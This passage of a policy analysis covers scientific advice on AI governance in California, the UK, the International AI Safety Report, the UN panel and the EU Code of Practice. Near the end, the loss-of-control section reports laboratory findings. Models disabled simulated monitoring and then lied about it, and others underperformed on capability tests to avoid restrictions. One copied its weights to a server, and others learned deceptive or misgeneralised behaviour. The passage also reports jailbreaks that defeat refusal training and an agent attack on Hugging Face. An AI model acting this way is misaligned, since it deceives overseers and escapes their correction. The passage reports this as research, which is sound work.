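| Thresholds that do not depend on company size or computing power alone | A limit of 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Weakened |

The whistleblower rules follow the group's suggestion to go beyond violations of the law by also covering specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, but they don't protect contractors or most ordinary employees. For thresholds, the legislature chose the measures the group trusted least, probably because companies can easily tell whether they meet them. A small developer with a dangerous model avoids the heaviest duties. However, the Act requires a state department to suggest updates to its definitions every year, which reflects the group's advice that thresholds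 should change with the technology.

Incident reporting under the Act is also narrow. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not qualify under that heading. The group had recommended starting with a narrow definition and reviewing it regularly. Whether the Act covers the incidents that worry scientists will depend on how that definition is revised.

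SB 53 is also much weaker than SB 1047. It does not make developers liable for a catastrophe or require them to be able to shut a model down. A company must publish and follow its safety framework, but largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The working group had not asked for any of the stronger measures, so leaving them out was consistent with its advice.

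### Independent auditing in 2026

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement before the final vote. This left the companies largely responsible for the "verify" part of the group's principle. Two 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, took up verification again.

In April 2025, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". The signatories included Russell, Lessig and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University. Under that spring's version of the bill, the state would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits. The plan resembles the "regulatory markets" that Hadfield proposed with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic,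 in which governments set goals and private regulators compete to achieve them.

Competition could produce better testing methods than a state agency would develop, but it could also reward certifiers that are easy on their customers. The state would have to withdraw those certifiers' licences, which would require experts who could recognise a poor assessment.

As first proposed in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and publish information about their services, and would let people report misconduct. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, required developers to hire an auditor. Several commenters had told the working group that AI auditing had few established firms and no agreed standards, and both bills addressed that problem. University researchers could help write standards or do the audits, but if developers pay them, they will need to disclose the payments more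 openly than the participants in the 2024 dispute disclosed their interests.

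## University scientists advising the UK government, 2023 to 2025

The UK government hired some academics for temporary jobs that let them test AI models, a year before California's governor asked academics for a report on AI risk. Other scientists advised the UK government from outside by giving evidence to parliamentary committees, speaking at a summit or sitting on an advisory board.

### The Frontier AI Taskforce

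In April 2023 ministers set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. They first wanted it to build up British AI and encourage its safe use, but over the following months its main subject became the risks. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair it. He found only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, among the roughly 1,500 civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rajkumar had paused his PhD to take the job.

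In September ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, which announced two academic recruits in its first progress report (2023). Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director while remaining an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and had signed the extinction statement in May.

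Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. Hogarth (2023) reports that the total passed 50 after 11 weeks and reached 150 by the end of October. The measure is crude because it rises with every recruit and doesn't measure how widely the researchers' views differ.

Working for the government gave these academics a chance at access to AI models that professors rarely get. The prime minister had already announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised deep access to their models, so the Taskforce's researchers could run their own tests. Hogarth thought a neutral body should develop such tests, not the companies. But the recruits gave up some freedom to speak, since civil servants may not publicly attack the policies of the ministers they serve. They also came under DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and, after leaving, the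 rules on which outside jobs former officials may take.

Bengio was the only university AI scientist among the first seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board. Three others worked in national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The remaining three were the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard and Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI.

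Hogarth's investments caused more concern than any professor's. He had invested in AI companies and agreed to sell his holdings in those that built foundation models or tools to make such models safe. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), nothing suggested a link between these investments and government policy. However, DSIT had set no deadline for publicly confirming that he had dealt with the conflicts. The committee wanted public confirmation within six months of any similar appointment.

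In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and moved its work on promoting AI to other parts of DSIT. Within about a year the institute had over 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's *fourth progress report*. Gal shared the post of research director with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, and Geoffrey Irving, who came from industry. Bengio was still on the advisory board.

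### The Bletchley Park summit

The government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited ministers, company heads, campaigners and academics. Bengio and Russell both attended, although the official guest list named only organisations, among them Oxford, Stanford, Berkeley and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The summit opened with demonstrations by the Taskforce's researchers, so academics on the government's staff helped shape what ministers saw first. A panel also discussed what scientists should do about the risks. Four weeks later, Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, described the panel's message to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 28 November 2023). She said the study of AI risk had to become "seriously scientific", with properly designed experiments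 that other researchers could repeat, and that the field had no tradition of this.

McLean's staff in the Government Office for Science had also written an annex to the discussion paper that the government published before the summit. She called the main paper a "call to arms" and the annex "honest brokerage", because it explained what people on each side thought. The annex offered several scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. It mainly described opinions about the future rather than the policy options Pielke's honest broker would present, but it still gave ministers a reason to doubt any single forecast. McLean added that others had called the annex one of the most balanced government accounts of the subject, though she was praising her own staff.

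The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that AI "poses significant risks", as the AI Safety Institute later reported. The countries at the summit also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, and the UK government (2023) commissioned Bengio to chair it. McLean joined the report's advisory panel for the UK.

### Evidence to Parliament

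In January 2023, before the Taskforce existed, Oxford academics Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen told a House of Commons committee that AI more capable than people might one day kill everyone. That summer, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee began a narrower inquiry into how large language models (the technology behind chatbots) would develop over the next three years. It questioned 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence.

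The committee listed eight of the 41 witnesses as holding university posts. Five were computer scientists: Russell, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton, Dame Muffy Calder of Glasgow and John McDermid of York. The other three specialised in law and policy.

These labels are an unreliable guide to independence. Lawrence held a chair named after DeepMind, but he told the committee he was speaking independently and warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture" by big technology companies, according to *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September. Regulatory capture means that companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. Phil Blunsom introduced himself as both a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models, but the committee's report gave only his company post.

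The committee also had an academic, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, as specialist adviser. He was a director of research at the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, whose staff were giving evidence to the inquiry. Wooldridge therefore agreed not to share information about the inquiry and, while it lasted, to avoid work on influencing policy in its core subjects. The committee published these terms and his other interests with its report.

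### Russell and Blunsom on existential risk

On 19 September 2023 the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Blunsom and Russell whether large language models posed a limited or an existential risk (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from them, and certainly none that called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He was more worried about crime, disinformation and people trusting the models with medical or legal decisions. Russell largely agreed about the models of 2023, but he was thinking about what researchers might build with them, and called them a "piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence.

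Russell thought the most important ability AI systems lacked was long-term planning in the real world. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plans 60 to 80 moves ahead. But a robot sends its motors a command every thousandth of a second, so planning the same number of steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. For example, someone decides to attend a committee meeting and leaves details such as which foot to move until later. He thought AI systems that could plan this way would be much more useful, but also much more dangerous, because overcoming human resistance takes long-term planning.

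He reported that some distinguished colleagues expected a solution in as little as five years. He was more cautious, but could not be certain it would take more than 20. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks on computers, which is part of what he thought was missing.

Russell also described a route to extinction that would not require a single superhuman AI system. AI systems talk to hundreds of millions of people, and they might gradually make Western countries and China more hostile to each other until a nuclear war began that nobody could explain. Lord Griffiths, a committee member, remarked that Russell had said this with a smile, and told him it "frightened the life out of me". Russell did not estimate how likely this scenario was. He had better evidence for a milder danger, citing research showing that simple algorithms selling goods in the same market learn to keep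 prices high together without communicating.

### How the committee weighed the evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took its scale of harm from the government's National Risk Register. On that scale, a catastrophe meant more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, and existential risk was a separate category. The committee judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. Its summary described wider concerns about them as "exaggerated".

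It gave little support for its ten-year forecast. It cited Blunsom's view, Russell's uncertainty and a submission in which the Oxford Internet Institute said existing models were far from having the necessary abilities. It also mentioned surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. It did not explain how this evidence led to the forecast, and it left out the five-year estimate that Russell had passed on and his scenario of nuclear war.

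A minister also could not tell from the report's wording how small the committee thought the risk was. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. If the committee meant the phrase that way, it left a 10 to 20% chance of an existential disaster within a decade, which hardly fits its description of that chance as "remote". More probably, the committee was using the phrase in its ordinary sense, which doesn't specify a probability.

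The committee drew more on its scientific witnesses' evidence when it considered catastrophic risk. McLean said she could describe step by step how a single case of swine flu would grow into a pandemic, but that nobody could do this for an AI catastrophe, so there were no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked AISI to describe the routes to catastrophe and the warning signs of each.

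Russell had told the members that he distrusted existing safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by marking it down each time it complies. His research group and others had found that they could defeat this training by placing an unintelligible string of characters before a question, or by using a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with changes that people cannot see. He wanted developers to build safe systems from the start and, as he had told the US senators in July, to prove them safe, like the builders of nuclear power stations. McDermid, an expert on safety-critical software, added that engineers could not yet analyse language models the way they analyse aircraft systems, where they can find and fix a fault quickly.

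The committee asked AISI to find ways of encouraging safe design. It also recommended compulsory safety tests for the most powerful models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall. It called relying on companies' promises naïve. These powers closely resemble what Russell had asked for in London and Washington. His views on regulation, which a peer could accept without believing that AI might end civilisation, influenced the committee more than his views on extinction.

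### A narrow circle of advisers

Several witnesses thought the government had begun listening to too few kinds of expert. In July 2023 DSIT disbanded the AI Council, a group of outside advisers on which Lawrence had served. In September it also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked on how to use AI for the benefit of society. Two days earlier, the Taskforce had announced its own board, which had a strong national security membership.

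Hall thought AI safety was important, but she told the committee that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks and was neglecting skills, the use of AI by businesses and help for disrupted industries. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, argued that large technology companies had shaped the Bletchley agenda.

The Taskforce's list of recruits and partners partly supports this criticism. Its researchers had worked at organisations including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety was also a partner. Many people in these organisations already believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which is presumably why they had the skills Hogarth needed. Exceptions included the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit whose founders joined on secondment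 to test the social effects of models.

In response to the critics, Hogarth said that national security was urgent and had to come before the opportunities. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, said DSIT had closed the two older bodies to become more agile, not because it had lost interest in their work, though he admitted the government's tone had swung between innovation and risk. McLean said that she and her colleagues had spent the summer preparing for a safety summit, which made their work look more one-sided than it was.

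None of this explains why the department needed fewer kinds of adviser to become more agile. The committee accepted that money was still going to research on fairness and to helping businesses adopt AI, but concluded that the government had shifted its attention too far towards a narrow view of safety. It wanted ethicists and social scientists among AISI's advisers.

Russell complained instead that governments consulted experts too rarely. He had spent days that year with national delegations at the OECD, trying to define AI in one sentence for a text that the EU's law would draw on. The existing definition required a system to have objectives set by people, which he thought excluded ChatGPT. Some countries wanted to count only systems that keep learning after release, which he said would exclude about 99% of existing systems. He told the Lords that hearings were useful, but that governments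 needed experts advising them every day as they wrote the rules.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI.

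Little changed for scientists who test models for dangerous abilities, and the institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. But scholars of bias and discrimination now had less reason to expect that the institute, the government's main employer of AI researchers, would want their advice. This went against the Lords committee's call for a broader group of advisers, though the institute still had social scientists studying questions such as how AI persuades people.

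The institute also began paying more academics to work on its problems while staying at their universities rather than becoming civil servants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, and Bengio joined its advisory board. But the fund's backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, both of which have a stake in AI.

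### How much of the advice became law

The Lords committee did not want a broad law on language models in 2024 because it thought the technology too new, but its proposal for compulsory tests would have needed legal powers. The government replied in May with *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), and Sunak called an election less than three weeks later. The Lords debated the report that November, under a Labour government. In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Strasburger (2024) praised the report as very thorough but objected to its finding on existential risk.

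Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Its first legislative programme, in July 2024, repeated the aim, but the government did not follow it with a bill. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. Russell had asked the Lords for a ban on some kinds of deepfake, but campaigners had pressed for this law, and it had little to do with frontier AI.

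The government's September 2026 update on AI contained no frontier AI bill. AISI therefore still needs a developer's agreement to test a new model, and it cannot order the company to hold back the release even if the professors it employs find a dangerous ability.

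## International scientific assessments: the AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two international efforts now review the science of AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report began with the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and covers the risks of the most capable models. The UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, also covers the benefits of AI and its wider effects on society. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

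### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the report, chose Bengio to chair it and owns the copyright. According to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the secretariat is based in AISI and provides operational support. For the 2026 edition, nine of the secretariat's 14 staff worked for AISI and the other five for Bengio's institute, Mila. One government and the chair's own institute therefore run the project from day to day, however many countries support it.

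Governments can object to a passage in the report, but they cannot make the writers remove it. Bengio takes final responsibility for the text. In his foreword to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to the writers' complete independence.

Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers besides the chair. The press release credits more than 100 experts as authors, but most of them advised or reviewed. Fourteen of the 33 writers list a university as their affiliation, four list a research institute such as Mila or France's Inria, and none lists an AI developer. Most of the other 15 work for non-profits and think tanks. The universities' share has fallen since the January 2025 edition, when they supplied 17 of 30 writers.

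Outside specialists read early drafts of each section. The combined draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the expert advisory panel that governments nominate. In 2026, 17 of the 24 senior advisers came from universities. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists 33 members of the advisory panel, of whom only five gave a university affiliation. Most of the others worked for governments or public agencies, and Japan's nominee worked for Sony. The panel lets governments see the draft and warns the writers of objections, but it adds few independent scientists.

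For the interim edition, Bengio and the secretariat tried to get the panel to agree. Members who still disagreed could have their views printed at the back, and only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, chose to. He thought the tone was too negative and might make the outlook seem bleak whatever policymakers did. He also wanted more on education, democracy and regulation, and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition has a section for dissenting views, so readers cannot tell whether later panels agreed with everything.

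Bengio excluded AI companies from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that they had driven most recent progress and published useful research on risk. Fourteen companies then reviewed the January 2025 edition, and 18 reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time. To help readers judge the evidence, the report puts an asterisk beside references from AI companies. It also marks preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed yet) if at least half the authors work for such companies.

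### Why the report recommends no policies

Leaving policy to governments made it easier for countries as different as China, Saudi Arabia and, in 2025, the United States to nominate panel members, because none had to endorse a form of regulation. It also lets scientists who disagree about laws work on the same text.

The AI Safety Report gives a minister only part of what she needs for a decision. Bengio and his co-writers acknowledged in January 2025 that good policy has to weigh benefits against risks, but they put the benefits outside the report's scope. They also left out how different kinds of regulation might affect the speed of AI development. A government considering licences for frontier models would want to know both.

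In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues ask whether there should be rules on what access and permissions AI systems get. They point out that keeping AI out of critical settings, such as energy grids, may sacrifice benefits, while allowing it in may increase the danger if safeguards fail. They don't estimate the size of either effect, so a minister can't tell from the chapter which is larger.

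The report has not always kept to this rule. The conclusion of the interim edition invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof. It said the principle implied an urgent need to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This is advice about how to spend money, though it does not propose a law.

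### From the interim edition to 2026

| Publication | Occasion | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Seoul summit | 75 contributors, about six months' work |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Paris summit | 96 contributors, company reviewers, more on open models |
| First update, October 2025 | None | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| Second update, November 2025 | None | Safeguards and risk management |
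| Second full edition, February 2026 | Summit in India | Over 100 contributors, narrower scope, scenarios and forecasts |

The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before it was published, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 beat many human experts on some tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It had also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers assessed its risks.

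The two updates in autumn 2025 were meant to close such gaps. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered capabilities. In the second, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) reported better methods for training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but wrote that it was often uncertain how well these methods prevented harm.

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report concluded that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, which is honest but compatible with almost any outcome. The 2026 edition also included four OECD scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction. The scenarios don't reduce the uncertainty, but readers can later compare them with what happened.

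### How the account of loss of control changed

Loss of control is the risk on which the report's contributors disagree most openly, and each edition describes it differently.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
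| Current systems | No significant risk | Unable to undermine human control | Early signs of relevant abilities, but below the level needed |
| Expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to consider | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe enough to consider | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |
| What the risk depends on | A range of social and technical factors | Abilities, and whether AI systems use them | Abilities, the tendency to use them, and where people deploy the systems |

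The report's first edition described the middle group of experts as seeing a "low" likelihood of loss of control. The second edition changed this to "modest" without citing a survey. The 2026 edition's summary of opinion omits the group that considered loss of control likely. Its main text still mentions experts who find even human extinction plausible, but "plausible" is weaker than "likely". A minister who read only the latest edition would underestimate how much the experts disagree.

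The writers also changed how they described the 2023 extinction statement. In the interim edition, they noted that hundreds of researchers had signed it, "though without explicitly referring to loss of control". In January 2025, they wrote that concern about loss of control was among the reasons people had signed. That is surely true of some signatories, but the earlier wording was more careful because the statement doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction.

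The explanation of why an AI system might resist control improved. Concern centres on misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Bengio and his co-writers traced it to two causes, illustrating each with an experiment. In the first, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries. Because they rewarded summaries that convinced them, the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, sometimes with invented quotations that the raters took for real.

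In the other experiment, the reward was right but the system learned the wrong lesson from it. Researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. The writers worried that a more capable system could learn to behave well only when watched, but added that there was little evidence on how likely this would be in practice.

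The kind of evidence changed too. The first two editions gave much space to mathematical models in which an AI system with almost any goal does better if nobody can interfere with it. Both also explained the argument's weakness, which is that some key models assume a system is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training, whereas developers can influence which goals it learns. The 2026 edition drops the mathematics and relies mainly on laboratory tests.

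Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated monitoring system after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored worse on tests of dangerous abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. These results come from artificial settings, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the same models usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and that real loss of control would require a combination of several abilities over a long time.

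The January 2025 edition was more useful in one respect, because its writers made a conditional judgement. They wrote that if AI progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out systems capable of causing loss of control within several years, but that such systems were otherwise unlikely in that period. A government could watch the pace of progress and adjust its plans. In 2026 the writers made no such judgement and called the timing uncertain, but they explained the disagreement better. Experts differ about what future systems will be able to do, how these systems will tend to behave and where people will use them.

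### The United States and the 2026 edition

The US government took part in the January 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was its nominee on the 2025 advisory panel, which represented 30 countries as well as the EU, the OECD and the UN. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues count 29 countries and the same three organisations, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed when the 2026 report came out that the United States had declined to back it.

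Although the US government withdrew, American scientists and companies still contributed to the 2026 report. Its writers include researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley, and several American developers supplied reviewers. The report therefore lost little expertise. The withdrawal mattered more politically, because most frontier developers are American and their government can now treat the findings as a matter for other countries.

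The January 2025 edition is weak evidence that the Trump administration ever supported the project, because it was finished while Biden was still president and published only days after Trump took office.

### The UN panel

According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel must write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can also publish short briefs on subjects of its choice. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where UN members discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel presents its yearly report there. Neither body can make binding rules.

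The panel's mandate excludes military AI. This probably made consensus easier, but it prevents the panel from assessing autonomous weapons or what armies do with the same general-purpose models that civilians use.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call that lasted just over five weeks, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. He put expertise first, but also considered discipline, region, gender and nominations from governments. The 40 were 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality.

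The consensus ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation argued that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that governing AI was not the UN's job. The UN replies that the panel only assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy. That answers the charge that the panel governs AI. But the UN hopes the assessments will inform governments' decisions, so a government that opposes international AI policy still has a reason to dislike the panel.

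Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Disclosure matters more here than in the International AI Safety Report because some panel members come from the private sector, while none of the report's writers work for a developer. Colleagues learn about an interest through disclosure, but the interest remains. The United Nations lists academia among the members' backgrounds but does not say how many members are academics. Any count would depend on how one classifies people with several posts, such as Bengio, who is a professor and co-president of LawZero.

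UN officials provide the secretariat, under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies. They do not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Gill had also been the UN's nominee on the advisory panel for the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report.

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa, a Filipino journalist and co-founder of the news site Rappler, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Her election reflects a broad idea of expertise. Someone who has spent years dealing with online disinformation knows things about AI's effects that a computer scientist may not.

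The panel had little time to prepare its first annual report, which the UN had planned to present at the Global Dialogue's first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, about 17 weeks after its first meeting. Delegates had less than a week to study it. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report had taken about six months.

### What the climate panel does differently

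People often compare both bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors. The authors review published research and revise their drafts after rounds of comments. Governments then accept the chapters as a whole but approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists attend the approval meeting and can refuse changes that contradict the chapters.

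| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | UK government, with the backing of the Bletchley countries | UN General Assembly | Two UN agencies |
| Government power over the text | Nominees may comment | None | Line-by-line approval of the summary |
| Subject | Risks of the most capable models | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI | Climate change, its effects and responses to it |
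| Pace | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with optional briefs | Roughly every five to seven years, with special reports |

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for governments to disown the result, because an official who disputes a finding contradicts something their own country agreed to. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence attributing climate change to people, and the delegates finally accepted a "discernible" human influence. By 2021, governments had approved a summary that called human influence on warming unequivocal.

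It also gives governments a chance to remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary, although the graphs stayed in the chapters. The procedure is also slow. The IPCC's sixth assessment lasted from 2015 to 2023, and a report on AI written at that pace would describe models no longer in use.

If the IPCC's rules had applied to the 2026 AI report, the United States could have delayed or weakened the summary instead of just withholding its support. The writers kept their freedom, but no government committed itself to the findings, including those on loss of control. British and Indian ministers praised the report in forewords, which don't bind their governments.

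The writers could adopt another IPCC practice without giving governments any power. IPCC authors use fixed terms for probability, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Where the evidence is too weak for a number, they state their confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree. The January 2025 edition described a "modest" likelihood of loss of control without defining the term, so two ministers could read it and plan for very different risks.

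### Scope, overlap and the choice of evidence

Seoighe's complaint that the interim edition neglected social effects became more relevant in 2026. The latest edition leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, and it has no separate chapters on market concentration or on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. Yet India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in his foreword that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for his country and the rest of the Global South.

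Bengio and colleagues defend the narrower scope by arguing that a careful review is most useful where the science is least certain, and that the UN panel would cover wider concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, but the UN panel had no members when the 2026 edition came out in early February, and it has only 40 people to cover a much larger subject.

The two bodies still overlap. The UN panel, which the United Nations calls the first global scientific body devoted entirely to AI, reports to a forum open to every member state. That distinguishes it from the International AI Safety Report more convincingly than the UN's contrast between the panel's continuing work and one-off reports, because the Report had already published two full editions and two updates. Bengio leads both, so they can coordinate easily, but their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between separate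 groups.

Slow publication remains a problem even with updates. The 2026 AI Safety Report states that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in January 2026, after the report's cut-off date but before its publication. The two figures are compatible because the longer average hides a recent acceleration, but the newer one is the better guide for planning ahead. One chart in the loss-of-control chapter shows tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, although the report elsewhere lists their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Faster publication would help, but it would leave reviewers less time to find mistakes.

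Companies supply much of the evidence, especially on loss of control. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report listed ten abilities that might help an AI system undermine human control, such as deception and copying itself. The list drew on five sources, four of which the report marked as company research. Bengio and his co-authors called evidence from independent evaluators especially valuable because companies have a financial reason to present their own systems favourably.

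Some of the non-company evidence comes from people close to the report. AISI, which houses most of the secretariat, carried out the tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. One remedy in the same chapter is to build AI systems that make predictions but do not act on their own, the approach taken by Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. Experts in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own and their colleagues' work, and the report presents LawZero's approach as one research direction among several.

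In 2024 Bengio wrote that the next edition should be more explicit about how convincing particular studies are. The 2026 edition partly does this, as each section includes a passage on gaps in the evidence. The chapter on loss of control concludes that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether the behaviour of today's models would develop into a real loss of control.

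## Independent experts and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The International AI Safety Report leaves policy to governments, but in the European Union, some of the scientists who worked on it have also written rules that AI companies follow, and several now help to enforce them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

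The Act describes the duties broadly. For example, it requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify the tests. The Commission left such details to a Code of Practice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that independent experts wrote the Code and that companies can use it to show that they comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

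### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, smaller firms, copyright holders, academics and campaigners. The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the text in four working groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
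| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante), Alexander Peukert (Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Céline Castets-Renard (Ottawa) |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford), Alexander Zacherl (independent) |
| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center), Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
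| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Anka Reuel (Stanford), Markus Anderljung (GovAI) |

Nine of the 13 worked or studied at universities. Bommasani was also a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI, and Rajkumar had been the only frontier AI researcher in the UK's technology department. The AI Office looked for expertise and independence from developers, and considered gender and geography. It did not exclude people who had worked in the industry, such as Zacherl, who had been at Google DeepMind.

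The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each draft, participants sent written comments and joined working-group meetings, but had no vote on the text. This gave 13 people a lot of influence, though a text that 1,000 participants had to agree on would probably never have appeared. Even so, the chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final version on 10 July. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

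### How the rule on external evaluation changed

External evaluation, in which people outside a company test its model, was one of the most disputed parts of the safety chapter.

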